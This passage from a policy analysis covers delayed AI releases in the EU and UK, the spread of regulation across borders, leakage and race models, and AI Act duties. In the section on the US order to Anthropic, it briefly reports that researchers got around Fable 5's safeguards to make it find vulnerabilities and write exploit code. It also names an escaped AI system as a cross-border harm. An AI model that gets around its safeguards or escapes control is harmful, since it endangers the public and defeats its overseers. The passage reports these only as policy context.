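Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, far more than the average. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. The EU waited once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to reach Europeans through Anthropic's own website. European programmers could build on the model from the first day, because Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the United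 States at the same time. The delay therefore inconvenienced ordinary users but can't have kept many of the model's dangers out of Europe.

Delays have become rarer. The companies may have hired more lawyers and become keener to sell everywhere as they turned from research to business. Regulators have also explained more clearly how privacy law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They released a few other models only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber.

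The study has several limits. Public sources often repeat a company's own explanation for a delay, and the company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was late. The sample includes no Chinese developers and no small ones, which might find European compliance harder to afford. Flagship models and minor updates count equally. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 but became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create new barriers.

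The study also measures when models arrived, which is little help in judging whether European rules changed them. A model that reached Paris and Chicago on the same day might be unaltered, have extra safeguards only in Paris, or have been redesigned everywhere to satisfy the EU. The 89 percent of releases that reached the EU on time are therefore strong evidence that companies are not withholding models on a large scale, but very weak evidence for the Brussels effect.

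### Similar laws, different regulators

AI companies have held back products more in the EU than in Britain, although the two markets have had similar data protection laws throughout the period when delays were common. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, so the text of the law alone is unlikely to explain the difference. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators' slowness in explaining how the law applies to AI.

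Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts was delayed longer in the EU than in Britain. Meta paused the plan in both in June 2024, after the Irish and British data protection regulators raised concerns. It resumed in Britain three months later, with a simpler form for users who objected. In the EU it waited about ten months, until April 2025, by which time the bloc's data protection authorities had issued a joint opinion on when developers may use personal data for AI.

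Product launches show a similar pattern.

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus, on Anthropic's website | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025 |
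| Muse, Meta's personal agent | September 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
| Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, for individual subscribers | September 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |

Britain got four of these six products before the EU and the other two at the same time. For Operator, the gap was about three weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). These cases all made the news because somebody had to wait, so they can't show how common delays are.

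Enforcement may not explain the whole gap between 11 and 7 percent. The gap is about 15 releases out of 375, and Meta's is much wider, so a few decisions by one company could account for much of it. The EU also has a competition law for large platforms, discussed below, that Britain never adopted. Still, the comparison suggests that a government can reduce delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening its law.

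### Meta's multimodal models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images, audio and video as well as text. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The underlying dispute was about the GDPR and training data. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, and it kept offering Europeans the text-only versions.

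Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had to use the licence to withhold them from the EU. When the first multimodal Llama models came out that September, the licence gave no rights to people living or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use finished products that others had built on the models. A European developer could probably have found a copy online, but using it would have breached Meta's terms. A news report from the time, *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, noted that the decision could also stop companies outside Europe from offering products there.

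When Llama 4 followed in April 2025, Meta released it everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. By then Meta's own chatbot had reached the EU, 18 months after its American launch. Meta was therefore serving European consumers itself while still refusing European companies the models.

### Apple Intelligence and Siri

Apple's dispute with the EU is about a competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to let rival products work with theirs. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU because of uncertainty about the DMA. It feared having to open its system to competitors in ways that would endanger users' privacy and security.

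The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones at the end of March 2025. Apple had said it was working with the European Commission on a solution, but it's unclear what, if anything, Apple changed before the European release. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also found it unclear how the delay was connected to Apple's stated concerns.

Some evidence supports Apple's explanation. European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence in English months before European iPhone owners. The Commission had applied the DMA to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS, so Apple withheld the features only where the law applied. But a company trying to put pressure on Brussels might have made the same choice, since many more Europeans own an iPhone than a Mac.

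In June 2026 Apple announced that its new AI version of Siri would not come to iPhones in the EU with the next operating system, iOS 27 (Mayo, 2026, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*). Apple said EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for releasing Siri under the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). This time it gave no release date. The GovAI researchers found that delays have declined, but they studied language models, so their finding may not apply to features built into phones.

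### Sora

OpenAI released Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, in December 2024 but left out the EU and Britain. A commentary in Fortune (2025) called Sora the "latest casualty" of European regulation. OpenAI had not tied the decision to a particular law, and it released Sora in both markets at the end of February 2025.

No relevant European law had changed in that time. OpenAI's lawyers may have needed those weeks to finish their checks, or the company may not have had enough chips for so many new customers at once. Commentators had treated a short delay as proof of a lasting problem. A count of withheld products in January 2025 would have included one that arrived in February.

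### Caution or pressure?

Companies say they delay products to avoid breaking the law. Oona Lagercrantz reports in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that many European policymakers suspect them of doing it to make the law look bad. When Apple held back its features in 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision practically an admission that Apple was trying to shut out competitors.

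Meta had good reasons to be careful. The Irish regulator had fined it €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it has far more personal posts and pictures to train on than OpenAI or Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google already offered Europeans models that could read images when Meta said the rules were too unpredictable. Meta also used the absence of its models from Europe, which it blamed on the law, to lobby for changes. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies including Ericsson and Spotify, that urged the EU to modernise the GDPR and warned that otherwise others would build on technology Europeans couldn't have.

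Most companies that delayed products released them a few months later under the same law, often after a regulator had clarified it or they had made some concession. Google, for instance, postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 when the Irish regulator raised concerns, and later agreed to give Europeans more information and protection. Companies trying mainly to force a change in the law would probably have waited until it changed, so caution seems the better explanation for most delays, including the many that were never publicised. Pressure is more plausible for Meta's models and Apple's features, because both companies publicised the delays heavily and named the rules they wanted changed. Internal legal advice from before those announcements would help settle whether pressure was the motive.

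A company can also act on both motives at once. Its lawyer may honestly advise that a launch is risky, and the company may then see no reason to hurry when the delay helps its case in Brussels.

Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might arrive a month or even half a year late if the delay ensured that they did people good. According to CEPA's article, consumers are likely to lose in the short run but may end up with safer products. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, is more worried. In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, he says policymakers should count delayed access among a rule's drawbacks when they design it.

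### What companies withheld after August 2026

The EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Since then, companies have held back several consumer agents, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users. In September, Google was blocking its agent, Gemini Spark, in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Constantin (2026) notes in *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* that Google gave no reason.

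OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Individual Pro subscribers in the same group of countries couldn't use it, while customers with Business Premium accounts could use it everywhere, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). OpenAI opened Dots to Europeans on 2 December, 64 days after the launch. Purchases through the service remained limited to Americans, according to Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026).

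OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the company limited Dots to Pro subscribers at first because Dots needs so much computing power. The need for computing power can't easily explain why a German Pro subscriber had to wait longer than an American one who paid the same price and used the same chips. Rules that protect consumers or their data seem a likelier reason, since business customers had no such wait. But OpenAI also routinely tries features on Americans first. In October it let American Pro users reach their agents by text message, a test that excluded Canada and Japan as well as Europe.

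Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, in Britain in late November and in the EU by 7 December (iTouch.hu, 2026, *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban*). Before the British launch, Meta revised its terms of use in talks with the competition regulator and made a voluntary commitment to the data regulator about monitoring (Radar Digital, 2026, *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA*). Politico compared the British and American terms and found that Meta accepts responsibility for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain (Bambridge, 2026, *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*).

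Muse is a good example of the third view, that companies split their products. Meta sells much the same agent in Britain and the United States but gives British users better legal protection. Contract terms are about the easiest part of a product to vary, because Meta only has to show customers in each country a different document.

None of these companies has publicly blamed the AI Act for the delays. A few months of data on a handful of agents is too little to judge the Act's effect, but the products did arrive quickly. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that EU countries are among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers, which gives it a strong reason not to stay out of the EU for long.

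Some developers have released models without publishing the summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. If it does need one, it chose to risk a fine rather than withhold the model. A study of release delays would miss such a case because the model was released on time.

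European rules can even give Europeans a product that other markets lack. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that after the EU made Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to the app in July 2026, but only in the European Economic Area.

### What small firms told the industry's pollsters

Surveys suggest much more disruption than the count of releases does. The App Association (ACT), a trade group, commissioned two surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. In the EU and Britain, 60 percent of firms reported delayed access to the most advanced models. Among firms there that develop AI products, 58 percent said regulation had delayed their own launches, and more than a third said they had removed or weakened features to comply.

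ACT depends heavily on funding from Apple, which has a stake in this question. Apple provided more than half of ACT's roughly $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. ACT's report opposes rules like the DMA and quotes an Austrian app maker who complains about having to wait for Apple Intelligence.

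The 60 percent and GovAI's 11 percent can both be true, because one late model can affect thousands of firms and the firms may also have been thinking of phone features. In the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, 44 percent of developers also said regulation had delayed their launches. The European figure is only 14 points higher, which means that much of what firms report must have causes other than the EU's stricter AI rules.

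ACT's estimate of the cost has a more serious problem. It claims that late models and launches cost the average small technology firm in the EU and Britain between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is money the firm could supposedly have saved by using AI sooner. The calculation starts with a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million. It reduces them to allow for firms that save nothing from AI, firms that face no delay, savings that don't depend on the late models, and savings that firms recover by other means:

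0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 0.18

Eighteen percent of $1.75 million is about $313,000, which ACT counts as the savings lost in a year-long delay. But the calculation leaves out how much AI saves, so it treats a firm that adopts AI as if it would save its entire budget. In ACT's survey, the median saving in Europe was 8.9 percent of costs, and multiplying by that figure reduces the $313,000 to about $28,000. The total then falls to roughly $38,000 to $90,000, most of it lost revenue that ACT calculated by assuming how much business a firm loses along with its clients.

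### When a local rule changed products elsewhere

The GDPR offers the best evidence that a rule can spread through products. In the 2022 article *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They recorded how often each site connected its visitors to outside companies, such as advertisers and firms that measure traffic. Websites cut these connections substantially, including those that the GDPR didn't legally bind. The fall was largest among less popular sites and for connections that collected personal data.

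Websites' removal of trackers for visitors outside Europe looks like the Brussels effect. A small site may not know which of its visitors are European, and running two versions costs more than removing a few trackers. Some larger sites found it easy to separate the two groups. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect. The law improved privacy abroad, but it also strengthened Google, the biggest company in the market, which gained market share as smaller suppliers lost more business.

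Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a harsher effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, also from 2022. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. When a developer deletes an app altogether, users everywhere lose it, so a European rule can remove products in countries that never adopted it. Whether that is good depends on the apps. The world loses little if a torch app that collected its users' contacts disappears, but half of the missing new apps might have been useful.

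Both studies cover a market made up largely of very small developers, while GovAI's study covers four very large companies. A company like Google can afford a separate European version or a long legal review, but a hobbyist app developer usually can't. Small AI developers may therefore respond to strict rules more like the app makers did, by either following one standard everywhere or giving up.

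Even one company's changes can spread unevenly, as OpenAI's dispute with Italy in 2023 shows. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Before restoring access, it added an age check for new users in Italy and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data in training. It also gave users everywhere a setting to turn off their chat history and keep those chats out of training, though it may have planned this already.

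Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, went further than a regulator required. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, Fortune reported that month.

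Waymo could easily have kept driving on freeways in Arizona after the California order, since it always knows which state its cars are in. Siegmann and Anderljung's point about testing better explains why it paused freeway rides nationwide. Once a company learns of a danger in one market, it knows about the same danger everywhere else it uses the software. An accident in Phoenix after the order would have been very hard to defend. Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide once that year, so it might have done the same without an order. The case shows most clearly how a single dangerous fault can lead a company to apply one market's restriction elsewhere. Paperwork rules, such as those on training data, are unlikely to have as strong an effect.

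### The order to Anthropic

The developer's own government caused the most abrupt loss of access to AI models. A June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, Fable to the public and Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by getting around Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with access to those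 models could check the claim.

Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised the government that it would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models.

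The new classifier applied to customers everywhere, so a demand from one government changed the product worldwide within three weeks. European regulators have rarely achieved anything so quickly. The EU can close its own market to a model, but the US government could in effect shut Fable down everywhere, which left Anthropic with no unaffected customers to rely on. The gain in global safety is less clear, if weaker models with fewer restrictions could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do.

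Europeans lost access to Fable even though no European rule blocked it. Some European lawmakers called America's power over access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access to the best models more than regulation does. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the US government's request before releasing them more widely in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the department could reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

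## What happens to risk when part of the activity moves

A strict rule can drive some risky work abroad and still leave the world safer. The result depends on how much work moves, how dangerous it becomes after moving, and whom it could harm.

### The break-even condition

The leakage rate, L, is the rise in risky activity elsewhere divided by the fall in the regulating country. Let k be the risk of one unit of activity abroad, divided by the risk of one unit at home before the rule. Each unit that disappears at home removes 1 unit of risk there and adds L × k units abroad, so world risk falls if

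L × k < 1

Suppose a rule cuts activity at home by 100 units and each unit is twice as dangerous abroad, so k is 2. If L is 0.3, 30 units appear abroad and add 60 units of risk, so world risk falls by 40. If L is 0.6, the activity abroad adds 120 units of risk and world risk rises by 20. World risk doesn't change if L is 0.5.

A government may care mainly about its own residents. Let g be the share of the harm from activity abroad that reaches them. If all the harm from activity at home falls on residents, their risk falls when

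L × k × g < 1

In the case where L is 0.6, if g is 0.25, residents face 100 fewer units of risk from home and 30 more from abroad. Their government could fairly call the rule a success, even though it increases total risk worldwide.

Economists have no good estimate for AI of L, the share of activity lost at home that reappears abroad. If L matched the OECD's 14 percent average for carbon leakage in manufacturing, the activity abroad would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the activity it replaced to cancel the benefit of the rules. L could be much higher for work that moves easily.

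The right baseline for k is how developers worked at home before the rule. Comparing a haven with the strict country's new standard instead makes it easy to overestimate k. In the battery case, the United States and Mexico had the same limit on lead in the air until 2009. Moving a battery to Mexico therefore raised the risk only if Mexican plants were dirtier than the old American ones or closer to people's homes.

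The condition also leaves out the activity that stays. Suppose the country in the example started with 500 units, and the rule made the remaining 400 units 10 percent safer. That would remove another 40 units of risk, so world risk would fall by 20 even at an L of 0.6. World risk can therefore fall despite more leakage when most developers comply by improving their work rather than stopping it.

Risk can also rise when no activity moves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. It finds that weak safety rules on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. One plausible reason is that the general-purpose company leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. A country that can regulate only local firms adapting a foreign model should worry about this even if L is zero.

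### Harm that stays local and harm that crosses borders

The size of g depends on the kind of harm. If the developer of a biased hiring tool moves abroad and sells only there, g is zero and residents of the strict country are safer whatever L and k are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harm may also occur outside the country where developers built a system. A cyberattack or an escaped system could do damage almost anywhere. In these cases, activity at home can also harm people abroad, so the residents' condition needs adjusting.

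Suppose a tenth of the harm from an escaped system would fall on the country's residents, wherever the system started. Residents then bear a tenth of the risk from each unit of activity, whether it happens at home or abroad. The two tenths cancel, so residents are safer only if L × k is below 1, the same condition as for the world. A government that applied g to foreign activity but counted all the harm from domestic activity as its own would badly underestimate the problem of leakage. For the worst harms, even a government that looks after only its own residents has good reason to care about leakage.

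### A hundred unsafe systems

This illustrative example applies the jurisdictional filter to a whole population of systems. The world has 100 unsafe AI systems, 70 of them in a strict region. A new rule removes 56 of the 70, but 14 of the 56 reappear abroad. People in the strict region can still reach half of all the systems abroad, for example over the internet.

| Unsafe systems | Before the rule | After the rule |
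|---|---|---|
| In the strict region | 70 | 14 |
| Elsewhere | 30 | 44 |
| World total | 100 | 58 |
| Reachable from the strict region | 85 | 36 |

The number of unsafe systems falls by 80 percent in the strict region and rises by nearly half in the haven. A journalist in the haven could accurately report an alarming increase, even though the world total falls by 42 percent. The leakage rate is 14 divided by 56, or 0.25, so the systems that moved would have to become four times as dangerous to cancel the gain for the world.

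Counting unsafe systems is a good way to measure the risk from hiring tools, because half as many biased tools should do roughly half as much harm. It is a worse way to measure the risk of catastrophe, because a single system may be enough to cause one. Suppose each unsafe system independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Cutting the number of systems from 100 to 58 lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 63 percent to 44 percent. If each system's chance is 5 percent, the same cut lowers it only from 99 percent to 95 percent. When each system is that dangerous, a filter greatly reduces the risk only if it leaves very few of them anywhere.

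### A race between safe and unsafe developers

These counts leave out how developers respond to each other. If an unsafe developer in a haven gets ahead, others may copy it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies such imitation using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more.

Two developers race to dominate some field of AI. In an example of a short race, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. In each round the developers share a benefit of 4 from their products, in proportion to their speed, and safety costs 1. A developer that ignores safety avoids this cost and works 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. It also earns nothing in any round in which it is found out. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that finish together split it.

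With a 60 percent chance of disaster and no detection, the average payoffs per round are:

| A developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

The unsafe developer's expected payoff of 61 per round comes mainly from the prize. It finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe developer needs, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it, and its products add 2.4. It has a 40 percent chance of keeping this total. A developer earns more by ignoring safety whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones. Two governments face the same dilemma when each can attract the other's companies.

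The prize is so large that the smaller sums can be ignored. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe developer's speed. At a speed of 1.5, the threshold is 33 percent.

But developers mostly settle on safety only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Above that level, being safe gives a better average result against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer can win the whole prize against a safe rival.

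| Region | Chance of disaster | What developers end up doing | What pays them best as a group | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignoring safety | Restrains them too much |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Safety | Helps |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Work safely | Safety | Changes little |

With more developers in the race, the dilemma region grows and the compliance region disappears, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. In a very long race, income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and most developers work safely. Han and colleagues find that these developers may be too cautious when the risk is low, in which case lighter monitoring would leave them better off.

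The claim that rules can restrain developers too much depends on how the model scores outcomes. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds a race takes, so finishing early is a gain in itself. If they had added up each developer's earnings over the whole race instead, the innovation region would have almost vanished, because two unsafe developers would split the same prize as two safe ones but might lose it all.

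The model also includes only what developers earn. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn about 62 each per round and two safe ones earn 51, so ignoring safety gives the better result in the model. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, and that harm came to more than about 53 per round for each developer, roughly what a safe developer earns, safety would be better overall. Han and colleagues tested disasters that hurt both racers and found that the regions for a short race stayed the same, but a pandemic or a large cyberattack would mostly hurt people who weren't racing.

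### Punishing only broken promises

To punish unsafe work only in the dilemma region, a regulator would need to know how risky a technology is and how much time developers save by ignoring safety, and it rarely knows either early on. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model in which developers decide whether to sign a safety agreement. Punishment slows down only those who sign and then break it.

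Under a voluntary safety agreement, a developer that is willing to sign works safely if its rival also signs but ignores safety if the rival refuses. Refusing therefore doesn't let a developer race against a slower, more careful rival. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this scheme with punishing all unsafe work and with no punishment. Punishing all unsafe work reduces it in the dilemma region but also suppresses it in the innovation region. The voluntary scheme reduces it substantially in the dilemma region and doesn't affect the innovation region.

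This is attractive if developers suffer the harm from their own disasters, but much less so if bystanders do, because developers who refuse to sign then go unpunished and their rivals respond by dropping safety too.

### If developers can choose where to work

Developers in these models can't leave, but the payoffs at a 60 percent chance of disaster can roughly illustrate what a haven would change. Suppose the strict country requires every developer to work safely and the haven requires none to. Two developers in the strict country earn 51 each. If one moves and drops safety, it earns 61, so it will leave unless being in the haven lowers its payoff by at least 10 per round, perhaps because chips are scarce there.

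After one developer moves, its rival earns only 0.6 at home but would earn 31 by following. The rival would stay only if moving cost it more than 30 per round. One departure can therefore set off another, even if moving costs are high enough to stop most developers from leaving first. Once both have moved, each earns 31 before moving costs, which is less than each earned when both were in the strict country.

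A haven is most tempting in the dilemma and innovation regions, where developers gain by ignoring safety. It attracts few developers in the compliance region, where they do better by working safely anyway. For work that is cheap to move, leakage is therefore likely to be a serious problem in the dilemma region, where regulation is most useful according to the model.

Later evolutionary models added regulators as players. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators receive funding when people use AI, whether or not they enforce any rules. Enforcement costs money, so in the basic model regulators always do better by not enforcing. This changes if users refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. Developers then tend to work safely, provided enforcement is cheap compared with the regulator's funding.

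A regulatory haven may have a reason to enforce some rules if it depends on customers' trust, but it has less reason to if its income comes from a few developers who sell elsewhere.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, come closer to letting developers choose. They study a proposal in which companies buy oversight from competing private regulators under one government. Their model matches each company with a regulator, and the company sees how thorough the regulator is before deciding whether to work safely. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies works badly, because companies work safely under a thorough regulator, which then has nothing to catch. Paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found works better. But companies in the model cannot escape the government that sets these payments, as they could by moving to a real haven.

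Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules. They suggest modelling each regulatory bloc as an island, with developers moving to islands they prefer and regulators copying the more successful ones, but didn't build the model. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which explores a similar game with AI agents as players, also leaves competition between regulators to future work.

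In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models for concentrating on races with one big winner. Several AI companies may prosper side by side, in which case a company would gain less by moving to a haven to finish first.

The game by Lancieri and colleagues lets companies leave a country, but it doesn't track a population of safe and unsafe developers or calculate total risk, so it can't provide values for L and k.

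### When one developer slows down

A strict rule may also affect developers who were never in the country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but would all lose from a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they use for capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and are partly taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

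If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the other two also slow down, but only partway. Risky activity elsewhere therefore falls, which makes L negative. But one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals still move much faster than they would under that rule. Gan warns that rivals might respond differently if the prize were divided another way.

Low leakage is therefore not enough to make a national rule effective. If a country has one of the world's three frontier laboratories and regulates it perfectly, most of the danger may remain even though nobody moves. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds that a leading country that slows down alone can lose its lead to a rival. The break-even condition doesn't include this strategic risk, which a government might fear more than losing a few companies.

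### People who chose to face punishment

Strict places can also attract people. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* in which people repeatedly chose between a group where members could punish each other and one where they couldn't. The 84 participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. After choosing a group, each person received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.

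If all 12 people joined one group and contributed everything, each would receive 32 tokens. But contributors would get back only about 0.13 tokens for each token they gave, so people earned more by keeping their tokens and sharing in what others gave. In the group with sanctions, members saw everyone's contributions and could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

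At first only 37 percent chose the group with sanctions, and its members earned less than those in the other group. By the last round 93 percent had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Both earnings figures include another 20 tokens that everyone received each round.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven. Only 64 percent of participants in Oxford ended up in the group with sanctions, and members of that group didn't earn significantly more in Oxford or Warsaw. The early reluctance to choose sanctions replicated less well, since more than half of participants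 in every laboratory chose them in the first round.

The result applies to companies only if the benefits of strict rules are limited to those that accept them. In the experiment, people outside the group with sanctions received nothing from its pool, but if strict rules make the world safer, developers in havens benefit too.

Suppose 11 people join the group with sanctions and contribute all their tokens, while one stays outside and contributes nothing. Under the original rules, each member gets 32 tokens from this part of the round and the outsider keeps 20. If all 12 shared the pool, each member would get about 29 tokens and the outsider about 49. Staying outside would then be the better choice, and the group with sanctions could easily lose its members.

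Some benefits of strict AI rules do stay with the companies that follow them. If customers have more trust in products from a well-regulated country, companies there can charge higher prices or sell more. Langdock seems to have hoped for something like this when it moved its parent company to Germany. The experiment is therefore more relevant to companies that sell trustworthy hiring tools than to those deciding how carefully to test a model for catastrophic risks.

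Companies also differ from the participants in ways that make strict rules harder to choose. Participants could switch groups for free every round and compare the earnings in both. A company pays to move and may never see how much its rivals spend on safety. The experiment also had no large prize for finishing first. In Han and colleagues' race, a company that joined the strict group too early could lose the whole market before the benefits appeared.

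## Can rules be written so that moving does not escape them?

A government's rules can still apply to a company that moves abroad if the company wants something from that government's territory, such as customers or chips. Governments can attach legal obligations to sales, bar imports, control chips or enforce shared minimum standards. None of these works well against a developer that already has its chips and uses its AI only inside its own company.

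### Duties attached to sales

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to *Recital 106*, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, they should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they train, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields thinks lawmakers added such passages to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

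Suppose a French newspaper posts a machine-readable objection to AI training, and a developer copies its articles in Texas anyway. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that copyright law is territorial, so the newspaper can't use European law against the copying itself. But if the developer sells the model in Europe, the Commission can order it off the market and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

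The legal basis for this is shaky. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the words about foreign training appear only in the recital, which isn't binding, and not in Article 53, which contains the duty. Quintais adds that it's unclear whether developers must fully comply, make reasonable efforts or merely have a policy. Meta and Google helped fund the research, and both would gain from a narrow reading, but anyone can confirm the gap by comparing the recital with the article.

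Enforcement may be weak too. The EU's AI Office checks whether a developer has a policy but doesn't examine the training data work by work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*. A developer could therefore have a good policy and not follow it. The Act doesn't require a policy from companies that only collect datasets for others.

A developer that never puts its model on the EU market has no obligations under this rule, so it could ignore every European objection and sell the model in the United States and Brazil. Quintais notes that research before release and models used only for internal processes are also largely exempt. In copyright, this gap mainly costs authors money. A similar gap in a safety rule would be more serious, because somebody could use a model never sold in Europe to attack a European hospital.

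For developers that do sell in Europe, the cost is the work of tracking objections and the loss of some data.

### The EU's carbon border charge

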